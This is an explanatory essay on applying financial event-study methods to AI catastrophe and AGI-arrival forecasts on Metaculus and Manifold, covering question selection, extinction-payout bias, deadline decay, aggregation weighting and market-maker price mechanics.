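# Event studies of AI catastrophe forecasts on Metaculus, Manifold and similar sites, 2023–2025

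## What an event study is and what forecasting sites record

Forecasting sites are websites where members of the public estimate the chances of future events. Several have catastrophe questions, about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will kill large numbers of people, do billions of dollars or more in damage, or wipe out humanity. There are also arrival questions, about when AI will reach some defined level of general ability. The sites keep a history of each question, so a researcher can look up the forecast from the day before an AI system did something alarming, or from a week after a laboratory released a stronger model. An event study tests whether the forecast moved more around such dates than it usually does.

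### The method in finance

The method comes from research on share prices. Suppose a company publishes its quarterly profits on a Tuesday and its shares rise 3% that day. The rise proves little by itself, because the whole stock market may have gone up. If the market rose 1%, and these shares usually rise about 1% on such days, then 1% is normal movement. The other 2% is what the announcement might explain. Economists call this remainder the abnormal return:

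AR = R − E(R | X)

Here R is the actual return over the event window, which is the days before and after the event that the researcher measures. X is what the researcher uses to predict R, in this case the market's return. E(R | X) is the return the researcher would expect if nobody knew about the event.

*Event Studies in Economics and Finance* (MacKinlay 1997), the standard account of the method, works through an example using 600 profit announcements by 30 large American companies between 1989 and 1993. MacKinlay counted an announcement as good news if profits beat the analysts' average forecast by more than 2.5%, as bad news if they fell short by more than 2.5%, and as no news otherwise. His event window ran from 20 trading days before the announcement to 20 days after, and he used the 250 trading days before that window to estimate how each share normally moved with the market. On the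 day of the announcement, the abnormal return averaged +0.965% for good news, −0.679% for bad news and −0.091% for no news. The standard errors were all about 0.1 percentage points, so chance could easily explain the no-news average but is a poor explanation for the other two.

Without sorting the announcements into good and bad news, a researcher would have concluded that profit announcements don't affect share prices. There were 189 good announcements, 238 bad ones and 173 that were neither, and the average abnormal return across all 600 was less than 0.01%. The good-news shares had also gained about 1% beyond their normal movement before the announcement, presumably because some investors knew or guessed what was in it. A window that opened on the day of the announcement would have missed half of the effect.

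Event studies are harder to do with forecasts than with shares. There is no broad index of forecasts comparable to a stock market index, so normal movement has to be estimated mostly from the question's own past. When MacKinlay did the equivalent for shares, using each share's own average return instead of the market's, his standard errors grew by a quarter to a third. The method also assumes that prices absorb news almost at once, but Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, expect Metaculus forecasts to adjust more slowly than financial markets because nobody trades there.

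It is easy to do half of an event study without noticing. Asterisk (2026), a magazine, reported that the forecast chance of a US recession in 2026 went from about 25% to about 35% when the Strait of Hormuz closed during that year's Iran war. That is a dated event and a movement. How often the same forecast moves ten points in a month when no strait closes is the other half, and without it the link to the event rests on plausibility. (In this case it is very plausible. With AI incidents it often won't be.)

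### What "5%" means on each site

Anyone can sign up for Metaculus and enter a probability, such as 5%, on a question. The site displays a community prediction based on the median of users' forecasts, with recent forecasts weighted more. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* states that the site is not a prediction market. Users don't buy or sell anything, but they earn a score and, in some tournaments, a share of a cash prize.

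The score depends on the logarithm of the probability that the user gave to the actual outcome. It is designed so that users can expect their best average score by entering the probability they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the roll of a die. The chance of a six is about 17%, and a forecaster who enters 17% will average −0.45 over many rolls (higher is better). Entering 5% lowers the average to −0.54, and entering 30% lowers it to −0.51.

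Metaculus displays a weighted median, so a figure of 5% means that half of the weighted forecasts are at or below 5% and half are at or above it. The site would show the same 5% if everybody agreed on it, or if a large minority thought the chance was 60%. An event study that uses this figure can therefore miss a real change of opinion. If a frightening incident led the most worried third of forecasters to double their estimates, and nobody else changed their mind, the median would stay the same.

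Manifold users bet with play money called mana. A user who thinks an event is more likely than the current price implies buys "Yes" shares, which raises the price, and a user who thinks it less likely buys "No" shares, which lowers it. A price of 5% means that a share paying 1 mana if the event happens costs about 0.05 mana. The current price is the one set by the most recent bet. It reflects only the views of people who bet, and gives more weight to those who bet heavily. A formula converts bets into prices, and on a question with little trading a single bet can move the price a long way. Users write the questions themselves, which Asterisk notes is not allowed on the real-money sites. This is probably one reason Manifold has so many questions about AI and the end of the world.

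Polymarket and Kalshi take real money and have the most money behind their prices. On these sites, 5% means that five cents is the midpoint between what buyers offer and what sellers ask for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens. Both sites seem to have little on AI catastrophe. According to Asterisk, about 90% of the money on Kalshi goes on sports, and more than 80% of the money on Polymarket goes on sports, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Asterisk found some dozens of AI markets, with $25 million in bets on which laboratory would have the top model on a given date, but it mentions none on mass deaths or extinction. This is not a full count, so a few such contracts may exist, but most of the record on catastrophe is on Metaculus and Manifold.

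Extinction questions also distort incentives on every kind of site, because nobody would survive to benefit from correctly predicting extinction. A Manifold trader who won such a bet would have no use for the mana. On Metaculus, the Baseline score gives 0 to a coin-flip forecast and 100 to a perfect one. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is 5% and enters that figure will score about +93 if humanity survives, while entering 1% would score about +99. If extinction comes, the 1% forecast would score −564 instead of −332, but nobody would be alive to see the score. These incentives push the displayed figures down, so a 5% forecast on an extinction question may well reflect a somewhat higher belief.

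A bias in the forecasts mostly cancels out in an event study if it stays constant, because the study compares a figure with itself a few days or weeks later. The bias becomes a problem when forecasts are so close to the floor (Metaculus accepts nothing below 0.1%) that little movement is left to measure.

### What could move the forecasts

The *incident hypothesis* is that catastrophe forecasts move after a publicly reported harm from AI or alarming behavior by an AI system. Such an incident gives forecasters, who previously had only arguments to go on, evidence about how often AI systems fail and how well their developers control them. If the hypothesis is right, forecasts on catastrophe questions should rise in the days after an incident. The rise should be largest on questions with a low threshold, since an accident that kills a few people bears more closely on the chance of an accident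 that kills a hundred than on the chance of extinction. Forecasts on arrival questions should not move unless the incident also reveals a skill nobody knew the system had, because a harm is usually little evidence about the pace of progress.

An incident could raise some catastrophe forecasts and lower others. A forecaster might expect a bad accident to bring regulation and more careful laboratories, and so lower their estimate for a really large catastrophe.

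The *release hypothesis* is that forecasts move when a laboratory makes a major new model public. Andrews and Farboodi reason that a release carries information about the rate of progress as well as about what AI can do today. Arrival questions should respond most directly. A model that beats expectations should bring the forecast date closer, a disappointing one should push it back, and one that meets expectations should leave it unchanged. As with the profit announcements, averaging over all releases without sorting them by how they compared with expectations could hide a real effect.

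What follows for catastrophe questions depends heavily on the deadline. Leaving aside catastrophes that weaker systems might cause, one can write

P(catastrophe by T) = P(general AI by T) × P(catastrophe by T, given general AI by T)

Suppose forecasters think general AI would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If an impressive release raises their forecast for general AI by 2030 from 30% to 40%, their forecast for catastrophe by 2030 should rise by a third, from 3% to 4%. Forecasters were already nearly sure that general AI would arrive by 2100, so the same release might raise that forecast only from 97% to 98%, and the forecast for catastrophe by 2100 from 9.7% to 9.8%, a change too small to notice. These numbers are made up, but Andrews and Farboodi report that by autumn 2023 the Metaculus forecast for human-level AI before 2040 was consistently above 95%. A forecast for catastrophe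 by 2100 can therefore rise noticeably around a release only if forecasters come to think such an AI would be more dangerous, for instance because an early arrival leaves less time for safety work.

The remaining possibility is the *null hypothesis*, that forecasts on both catastrophe and arrival questions move no more around incidents and releases than around placebo dates, which are drawn at random for comparison. Forecasts may still drift as a deadline approaches, as new users join, or as forecasters gradually take in news that has no particular date. The null hypothesis is a serious possibility even for arrival questions, where forecasts have moved a long way overall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes Metaculus forecasts of arrival that went from about 50 years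 away to about five. A shift of that size could have come in steps on release days, or gradually with no single day standing out.

The incident and release hypotheses can both be true, and the arrival questions are the best way to separate their effects. If the forecast on a catastrophe question jumps while forecasts on the arrival questions stay flat, forecasters have probably learned something about danger. If both move in the same week, news about the pace of AI is the simpler explanation, even if an accident dominated the newspapers.

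### What research exists

There appears to be no published event study of catastrophe questions. A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none, but it didn't cover blogs or the press, so an informal one may exist.

The most closely related studies do not examine catastrophe forecasts. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields at the time of 30 model releases, and used a Metaculus question about when advanced AI will arrive to sort the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, used the same question with a set of 47 models, about half of which anyone can download and modify. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) applies the event-study method to share prices, using 29 releases by leading laboratories and 36 by others, and reports that companies more exposed to AI did better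 than less exposed ones in the days around major releases.

Bond yields are a poor substitute for catastrophe forecasts because they don't separate hopes about AI from fears about it, as Andrews and Farboodi explain. In the standard theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or if they doubt that they will be alive, so both beliefs push real interest rates up. A catastrophe question has its own faults, but it at least covers only the fears.

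*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) uses data closer to what an event study needs. It follows 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to study the errors AI forecasters share. This shows that a researcher can assemble Metaculus histories from before and after a dated event. But the sample contains only resolved questions, and most catastrophe questions will not resolve for years or decades.

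Besides these studies, scattered articles and forum posts report what a catastrophe question's forecast was on a particular day. Two such readings, one before an incident and one after, show how much the forecast changed, but not how much it moves in an ordinary fortnight. Measuring that requires the question's full history.

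## Choosing catastrophe questions and following them as they open, close and run out of time

Most catastrophe questions are poorly suited to event studies. A good one opened well before the event, kept its wording afterwards, and has a deadline far enough away that the outcome is still uncertain. It also has a fair number of forecasters and a probability that doesn't stay near zero. No question on Metaculus or Manifold meets all of these conditions, so the researcher has to decide which faults to accept.

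### The main questions

The longest-running set is the Ragnarök series on Metaculus. It began in October 2018 with Tamay's (2018) *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, which covers a fall of that size within any five years, from any cause. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), posted two days later, is about whether AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) is about whether an AI catastrophe would cut the population by 95% or more if one happened.

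Multiplying the three figures gives an implied chance that AI wipes out nearly everybody by 2100. With readings from 2025 of 35%, 27% and 30%, this is

0.35 × 0.27 × 0.30 = 0.028

or just under 3%. lbiii (2024), in *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000*, asked for something similar in a single step, and forecasters there put it at 2%.

The table lists these questions and the others that matter most, in shortened wording. The forecaster counts are from 2025 and 2026. "By" before an opening date means the question was already open on that date.

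| Question | Threshold | Deadline | Opened | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, Ragnarök: will the population fall sharply? | 10% within 5 years, any cause | 2100 | 11 Oct 2018 | 413 |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök: if so, was AI the cause? | The same 10% fall | 2100 | 13 Oct 2018 | 468 |
| Metaculus, Ragnarök: does an AI catastrophe kill nearly everyone? | 95% fall | End of 2099 | 13 Jan 2019 | 304 |
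| Metaculus: will AI bring the population below 5,000? | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 11 Aug 2024 | 76 |
| Metaculus: AI malfunction, lower threshold | 100 deaths or $1 billion | Before 2032 | By early 2025 | 141 |
| Metaculus: AI malfunction, higher threshold | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | Before 2032 | By Oct 2024 | 41 |
| Manifold (Martin Randall): will AI wipe out humanity? | Extinction | Before 2030 | By 2023 | – |
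| Manifold (Eliezer Yudkowsky): the same, canceled in 2027 | Extinction | Before 2030 | By early 2025 | – |
| Manifold: will AI cause a costly incident? | $1 billion or 100 deaths | Each year-end, 2025 to 2030 | By Apr 2024 | 71 |

For studying incidents, the 100-death malfunction question looks like the best choice. Its threshold is close to accidents that could really happen, forecasters can expect to be around when it resolves, and its deadline lies well beyond 2025. Its weakness is that the community prediction had already reached 80% by October 2025, so an alarming incident could not push it up very far. The 1,000-death version has more room, since it stood at 40% that month, but only 41 people had forecast on it. (It is at least a year older than that reading: Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters, was quoting it in October 2024.)

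Choosing a question is harder for studies of model releases. The question with the most participation in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether AI was the cause of a catastrophe, and it was open for all of 2023–2025. It measures AI's share of the total risk, which can change even when forecasts of AI risk don't. If forecasters see a 5% chance of a catastrophe from AI and a 15% chance of one from everything else, AI's share is 5 in 20, or 25%. If a peace treaty then cuts the other risks to 10%, AI's share rises to 5 in 15, or 33%. A researcher can guard against this by multiplying the share by the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause, provided both readings come from the same day.

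The any-cause question is also useful as a control. An incident involving AI should move it less than it moves the AI questions, and if all the questions move together in a given week, the cause is probably something else. *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017) is the busiest question of this type, with about 1,700 forecasters and 374 comments, but it is much less useful than its popularity suggests because its community prediction is 1%, where a median hardly moves. It also isn't a clean control, because the leading risk factor in the user vote on its page is an AI smarter than humans that wants to wipe them out.

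The question about a population below 5,000 opened too late to show a response to events in 2023 or the first half of 2024, and its 2% forecast is also near the minimum. The Manifold extinction markets that end in 2030 should in principle be the most sensitive to a model release because their deadline is near, but they have a different problem.

### Nobody collects on YES

*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* works out how far the lack of any payout after extinction distorts prices, and the result applies to many questions besides those on extinction itself. The argument treats extinction as if it canceled every bet and returned the stakes. A trader buys a YES share on some event E at price p, and X stands for extinction before the market settles. The share is worth its price if

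p = P(E and not X) + P(X) × p

The left side is what the trader pays. On the right, the trader receives 1 if E happens and people survive, and gets p back if they don't. Solving for p gives

p = P(E and not X) / (1 − P(X)) = P(E, given not X)

So the trader should pay the probability that E happens *given that humanity survives*. On an extinction question, E and X are the same event, so the break-even price is zero whatever the trader believes. The article suggests this is a large part of why Polymarket and Kalshi list no extinction contracts, since everybody could buy NO and expect a profit.

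The distortion is small on questions with low thresholds. If a trader sees a 40% chance that AI kills at least 1,000 people, including a 5% chance that it kills everyone, the break-even price is 0.35/0.95, or about 37%. On questions with high thresholds, the distortion can remove almost all of the forecast probability from the price. If a trader sees an 8% chance that AI kills more than a twentieth of humanity, including a 7% chance that it kills everyone, the break-even price is 0.01/0.93, or about 1%.

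Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thinks extinction by AI is very likely, commented on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans* that in most cases where AI kills that many people, it kills everyone. That leaves a narrow case in which about half a billion people die and Manifold still pays out. He thought the most likely route to this was somebody using a weaker AI to engineer a pandemic, and he wasn't sure that would count. Another user reasonably asked why the death toll would jump from nobody to everybody. The market had seven traders and a price of 5%.

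The formula treats a canceled bet as a refund, although the trader has had no use of the money in the meantime. The correction is usually trivial for a market that closes within a year, because only an extinction before the market settles can affect the price.

Prices on Manifold's extinction markets are nevertheless well above zero, so some traders must be buying for reasons other than the final payout. When Kendiukhov advertised several such markets in *AI Doom Markets*, a reader replied that they were in effect "mana-weighted polls". This is a smaller problem for an event study than for anyone who wants to know the true risk, because a poll can still show a change of opinion. But nobody earns anything by correcting the price quickly, so the change may appear late.

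Yudkowsky tried to restore the reward with his own Manifold market on whether AI will wipe out humanity before 2030. The market resolves N/A ("not applicable") in 2027, and traders then get their mana back. Until then, profits and losses count toward a trader's current balance, so someone who buys YES at 10% and sees the price go to 15% can sell and use the gain for other bets. In effect, traders are betting on what other people will believe later. This is close to ideal for an event study, because a trader who expects a new model to frighten people has a reason to buy on the day it is released.

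In early 2025 the price was 13% on Yudkowsky's market and 5% on a similar market, created by Manifold user Martin Randall, that has no such cancellation. The gap may exist because the payout problem lowers the price on Randall's market by more than half, or because Yudkowsky's market draws people who already agree with him. We can't separate the two explanations with one pair of markets, and I doubt that either accounts for the whole gap.

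The workaround has two weaknesses. Canceling a Manifold market normally takes back traders' profits, as one user complained about another market, so a successful trader may in effect have had only an interest-free loan until 2027. The incentive also fades as the cancellation approaches. On the last day, traders have no later price to bet on, so nothing anchors that day's price, and traders who expect this have less reason to care about the price a week earlier. This fading matters little for readings from 2023–2025, which are far enough from the cancellation.

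Another way around the problem is to pay the pessimist in advance. In a bet published by Econlib (2017), the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at the start, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky can therefore spend the money before any catastrophe. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, the bet is worthwhile for him only if he thinks the chance of doom is above about 35%. But an event study needs a series of readings, and a private bet like this one gives only one in thirteen years.

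Metaculus scores have the same flaw, and some users have commented, not always seeming to joke, that the best strategy is to enter the lowest number available. The reply is that the incentive is tiny for a question closing in 2100. Understating the risk today benefits a forecaster only if Metaculus still exists in 2100 and the forecaster is alive to see the score and still cares about it. With rough guesses of 6%, 1% and 15% for these three conditions, the chance that all of them hold is 0.06 × 0.01 × 0.15, or about 1 in 11,000, so even a slight wish to be accurate should outweigh the incentive.

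This reply is convincing about shading, but the same arithmetic removes the reward for accuracy, so only goodwill or curiosity brings a forecaster back to update a 2100 question after a model release. The reply also doesn't apply to questions that end in 2030, when most forecasters can expect to be alive to see their scores.

### What counts as damage

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable model, and technology shares lost roughly $1 trillion in value. Whether that loss counts as damage caused by AI depends on the question. The creator of Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* generally excludes stock market swings, including a fall in a company's shares after its AI says something embarrassing. At least two other Manifold catastrophe questions, one with a threshold of $1 trillion, did not explicitly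 exclude them, so a model release could raise those forecasts even if nobody had become more afraid of AI.

Questions with nearly the same headline can also resolve differently on the same accident. Manifold's $1 billion market counts each death as $10 million of damage, so an AI-piloted aircraft crash with 60 deaths and $400 million in other losses would exactly reach the threshold. The same crash would fall short on the Metaculus malfunction question, which requires at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in economic damage. The Metaculus question also excludes disasters caused by human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system. But when a Manifold user described people who neglected to check on an AI although their contract required it, the market's creator called that a clear YES.

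Disputes of this kind tend to break out right after an event, which makes price changes hard to interpret in an event study. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. A user commented on the $1 billion market that the threshold might already have been met, if ChatGPT or something similar had written the bug. The creator was reluctant to blame an AI for code that a human had reviewed and submitted. A trader who bought YES that week might have become more worried about AI, or might only have been guessing how the creator would rule. Reading the comments from each event window is tedious, but it is the only way to tell which.

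### Questions that open late, change or close

Researchers can usually follow a single company's share price for years, but forecasting questions open, close, change their wording and expire. These changes break up the data series, and each type of break needs its own correction.

A question that opened after an event can't be used to measure how forecasts responded to it. lbiii's question opened in August 2024, so it has no forecast for OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and it would be a mistake to substitute the product of the three Ragnarök figures. A study can avoid this problem by setting a minimum history in advance, perhaps 60 days before the event, and dropping every pairing of question and event that falls short. This also excludes the first few weeks of each question, when the forecast moves mainly because new forecasters are joining. People often write a question because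 something has just alarmed them, so a set of questions chosen today will also lean toward whatever turned out to be worrying.

Rewording is harder to spot because the title stays the same and the price history continues without a break. In February 2025 the creator of the $1 billion market clarified that a disaster counts if a human simply tells an AI to cause it, but not if the AI serves only as a research assistant. A bigger change came in December 2025 on Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?*. Its creator ruled that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars count if they add up to 1,000 over the years, even if the cars are safer than human drivers. That makes YES considerably more likely without any news about AI. The $1 billion market, by contrast, doesn't count cumulative damage from separate incidents. The researcher should date each clarification, end the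 old price series there and start a new one, and discard any event window that contains the change.

A search of open questions misses those that have expired. dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, asked whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The question opened in May 2023, attracted 84 forecasters, and resolved No with a last recorded forecast of 0.5%. Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) ran from September 2023 to the end of 2024, attracted 132 forecasters, and also resolved No, at 0.4%. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) Both questions belong in the sample because they were open during many of the releases and incidents of 2023 and 2024. Their last few months are of little use, though, because little time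 remained for the event to happen and the forecasts were already near their minimum.

The last kind of break comes from how the site combines forecasts. Besides the community prediction, Metaculus has calculated a separate "Metaculus prediction", which gives more weight to forecasters with good track records. At one point the Ragnarök series implied a 12.16% chance of a 95% fall in population by 2100 according to the community prediction, and 3.66% according to the Metaculus prediction. Anyone who took the first figure from one article and the second from a later one would conclude that the risk had fallen by 70%, when only the formula had changed. The two aggregates should never be joined into one series. It is safer to leave out figures from old articles that don't identify the aggregate used.

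### What time does to a forecast

Manifold's $1 billion market has a separate price for each year-end. In July 2025 Manifold displayed a price of 15% for "2025 or earlier", and by October the price was 8%. The price for "2030 or earlier" was 71% on both dates, so the fall in the 2025 price does not by itself show that forecasters had become much less worried over the summer or that some event had reassured them.

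The obvious explanation is that a forecast with a deadline should fall as long as nothing happens, because there is less time left for it to happen in. To remove this effect, one can convert each probability into a yearly rate. If the danger is constant, the probability P of at least one such incident in the next T years is

P = 1 − e^(−λT)

where λ is the yearly rate. Rearranging gives

λ = −ln(1 − P) / T

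In mid-July, about 5.5 months (0.46 of a year) were left in 2025, so a price of 15% corresponds to an annual rate of 0.35, or about a 30% chance of an incident over a full year. In mid-October, 2.5 months were left. At the same rate, the price should have been 1 − e^(−0.35 × 0.21), or about 7%. The actual price was 8%, so the shorter time left accounts for the whole fall, and the implied rate rose slightly, to 0.40.

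The table repeats the calculation for the other deadlines.

| Incident by the end of | July 2025 | October, if only time had passed | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 15% | 7% | 8% |
| 2026 | 34% | 29% | 25% |
| 2027 | 45% | 42% | 45% |
| 2028 | 53% | 50% | 54% |
| 2029 | 55% | 53% | 62% |
| 2030 | 71% | 69% | 71% |

The 2030 price stayed at 71%, but three quiet months should have lowered it by about 2 points, so it rose very slightly after adjusting for the passing time. Only the 2026 price fell by more than the passage of time would explain.

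These calculations assume that the July prices were fresh, but they weren't. According to Manifold, all six were the same in April. If the 15% reflects what traders thought at the beginning of April, with nine months of the year left, it implies a rate of only 0.22, and the October price should have been between 4% and 5%. A price of 8% would then mean that traders had become noticeably more worried. We can't choose between these accounts without the date of each bet, but neither supports the impression that worry had halved.

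The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If forecasters expect AI to become more dangerous as it grows more capable, they will place most of the risk near the end of the period, and a quiet month at the start should lower the forecast by less than the formula implies. This could matter for a market with a deadline five years away, but it makes little difference over the last few months of 2025.

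Over a two-week event window, the effect of time depends almost entirely on the deadline. In mid-October 2025, two weeks without an incident should have lowered the "2025 or earlier" price by about 1.4 points and the "2030 or earlier" price by about a quarter of a point. On a question that closes in 2100, the effect is too small to see. In a study that mixes near and distant deadlines without a correction, catastrophe forecasts will therefore tend to fall after events of every kind and after placebo dates.

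When a deadline passes, the researcher can continue with the next one, as people who study oil prices switch from an expiring futures contract to a later one. The two levels won't match, though. In October the 2025 price implied a rate of 0.40 and the 2026 price a rate of 0.24, so a series that jumped from one to the other would show a large drop in risk on the day of the switch. It is better to calculate the changes within each deadline and then join them.

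Yearly rates also allow rough comparisons between forecasts from different sources. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, was 70%. These forecasts cover about 24 years, while Manifold's 71% covers five, so the yearly rates are about 0.04 and 0.05, against 0.24 on Manifold. Part of the gap may come from the money threshold, which is a hundred times higher in the Institute's survey, though its threshold for deaths is lower.

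### Prices that contradict each other

The rise in Manifold's "2029 or earlier" price from 55% in July to 62% in October, the largest of the six in the table, is suspect. In July, the neighboring prices were 53% for 2028 and 71% for 2030. Together, the three prices implied a 4% chance of an incident during 2029 if none had happened by the end of 2028, and a 36% chance during 2030 if none had happened by the end of 2029. Hardly anyone can have believed that. By October, the implied chances were a more sensible 17% and 24%. Most likely somebody noticed that the 2029 price was out of line and bought it up. An event study that credited the 7-point rise to an incident in August would probably be mistaking a pricing correction for a reaction to news.

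Markets with different death thresholds can contradict each other even more plainly. In early 2025, two Manifold markets in the same series, each with fewer than 15 traders, gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029 and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. Every disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000, so the second probability should be at least as high as the first.

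In theory, a trader could profit from a contradiction like this without risk. Buying YES on 1,000 deaths for 55 and NO on 10,000 deaths for 44 would cost 99 and return at least 100 however many people died. But the profit is about 1%, even before accounting for how the purchase itself moves the prices, and the trader might have to wait until 2029 for it. Sarma and colleagues argue that prediction markets are weak on distant questions in general for the same reason, because they lock up a bettor's capital until the question resolves.

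Extinction markets contradict each other, and traders have even less incentive to correct them because nobody could collect on YES. A Manifold user pointed out that a market on human extinction before 2030 from any cause had a lower price than Randall's market on extinction by AI alone. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader category that contains it. Prices for different deadlines are also inconsistent. In early 2025, the markets on AI wiping out humanity by 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150 were all priced between 12% and 13%, no higher than Yudkowsky's market for 2030, at 13%. Having many traders may not fix this. According to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, the Manifold market for 2100 had 814 traders and a price of 14% in 2026, but those traders couldn't collect on YES either.

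A researcher can check for such contradictions before looking at any event. Prices should never fall as the deadline moves later or rise as the threshold gets higher. If two markets break these rules, a later movement that corrects the inconsistency is weak evidence of a reaction to news. It is safest to leave that movement out or average the related markets into one series.

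## Telling a change of opinion from a single bet or a stale forecast

The figure shown for a catastrophe question can move without anyone changing their mind, or stay the same for months after many people have. Both problems are worst on questions with few forecasters or traders, and most catastrophe questions have few of either. The type of error depends on how the site combines forecasts or bets into a single number.

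### How Metaculus weights forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user and numbers these from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1 and the newest is N, the number of forecasters. Forecast number n gets a weight proportional to

w(n) = e^√n

The community prediction is the median under these weights.

Near the top of the list, the weight halves about every 1.4√N places. The latest 1.4√N forecasts therefore carry roughly half of the total, or slightly fewer on small questions. Adding up the weights for four of the questions from the previous section gives these figures:

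| Metaculus question | Forecasters | Latest forecasts carrying about half the weight | Weight of the newest forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI malfunction, higher threshold | 41 | 7 | 8.8% |
| AI brings the population below 5,000 | 76 | 10 | 6.3% |
| AI malfunction, lower threshold | 141 | 15 | 4.5% |
| Ragnarök: was AI the cause? | 468 | 28 | 2.4% |

On the question with 76 forecasters, the oldest 38 forecasts together carry only about 5% of the weight.

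This makes the figure slow when few people come back. Suppose all 76 forecasters have entered 2%, and an incident persuades every one of them that 4% is right, but only three a month get around to updating. The community prediction stays at exactly 2% until the new forecasts carry more than half of the weight. That takes eleven updates, or nearly four months, and then the figure doubles in a single day. An event study would find no reaction to the incident and a large one to whatever was in the news four months later. (Real forecasts are more spread out, so the real figure would creep up instead of jumping, but the delay would be similar.)

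The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age. If nobody enters a forecast for a year, the newest one still has 6% of the weight. Metaculus also lets users "reaffirm" a forecast by entering the same number again, which makes it the newest. A pessimist whose old forecast had almost no weight can raise the figure by reaffirming it, without becoming more pessimistic.

Withdrawals have a similar effect. In an example from Metaculus, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the middle forecaster withdraws, the community prediction drops to 50%, though neither of the others has changed their mind.

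By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user updates or reaffirms it. Metaculus announced updates to this feature on 18 June 2025, so a researcher should check for a break in the series around that date. The rule does little on the longest questions, since 10% of the lifetime of a question running from 2018 to 2100 is about eight years. Metaculus's formula for weighting forecasts seems to have stayed the same from 2023 to 2026.

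### From 1% to 7% and back to 2%

will_aldred (2024), in *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?*, posed a question that opened in July 2024 and closes at the start of 2036. (AGI is artificial general intelligence.) On 8 October 2024, Metaculus displayed 1% for it, from 70 forecasters. In early 2025 the figure was 7%. By 28 October 2025 it was back down to 2%, with 142 forecasters.

Someone with only the first two readings would probably go looking for the event that made forecasters seven times as worried, and the winter of 2024–2025 offers several candidates. But the October 2024 page also gave the mean forecast, which was 13.2% when the median was 1.0%. If half of the weight was at or below 1%, the other half must have averaged at least

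(13.2% − 0.5 × 1%) / 0.5 = 25.4%

assuming that the site weighted the mean and the median in the same way. So the forecasters were split between people who thought extinction very unlikely and people who thought it a serious possibility. When a crowd is split like this, the median can travel a long way on a few arrivals.

In an invented example, 52% of the 70 forecasters' total weight is on forecasts of 1% or below, 8% is between 1% and 7%, and 40% is higher. Three newcomers then join and each enter 20%. Because their forecasts are the newest, they get about 18% of the total weight, leaving 82% for everybody else. The share of weight at or below 7% falls from 60% to 0.60 × 0.82, or 49%, so the median rises above 7% even though none of the original 70 has changed a forecast. A few newcomers who enter 1% could bring the median back down.

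We can't tell from three readings whether this happened. Between October 2024 and October 2025, 72 people joined the question, or about 2.6 a fortnight on average. That many new forecasters can move the median of a split crowd, but they are far too few to show that the crowd has changed its mind.

Popular questions about when AGI will arrive are much better in this respect. When one of them had 298 forecasters, it received nearly 18 new forecasts in a single week, and its median date moved from 2043 to 2039. A shift like that would take months under the weighting formula on will_aldred's question, unless many earlier forecasters returned to it.

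### What one bet does to a Manifold price

Manifold's prices come from a different mechanism, called an automated market maker. A market maker, as *Designing Prediction Markets* explains, always offers both to buy and to sell, so a trader doesn't have to wait for somebody who wants the opposite trade. On Manifold, a program does this from a pool of shares. In its simplest form, the pool holds y YES shares and n NO shares, and the program follows two rules:

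y × n = k

price = n / (y + n)

The constant k measures how deep the pool is. When someone bets m mana on YES, the program turns the money into m YES shares and m NO shares, because one share of each will together always pay 1 mana, and adds them to the pool. Then it gives the trader enough YES shares from the pool to bring y × n back to k.

A pool with √k = 1,000 and a price of 5% holds 4,359 YES shares and 229 NO shares. A bet of 104 mana on YES raises the number of NO shares to 333, so the number of YES shares has to fall to 3,000. The trader gets 1,463 YES shares, and the price doubles to 333/3,333, or 10%.

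Another trader who thinks 5% was right would have to buy NO until the pool again holds 4,359 YES shares. That costs 1,359 mana, 13 times what the first trader spent, because NO shares are expensive when the price is low, at about 0.93 mana each here. If the event never happens, the trader earns 104 mana, a return of less than 8%, and may have to wait until 2030 for it. Many people would reasonably leave the price alone.

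The first trader can undo the move much more cheaply by selling the 1,463 YES shares back for 104 mana. But if that trader loses interest and keeps the shares, the price can stay at 10% for weeks after one small bet. An unreversed rise on a low-priced market is therefore weak evidence that other traders agree with it.

For any pool of this kind, raising the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

√k × ( √(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − √(p₀/(1 − p₀)) )

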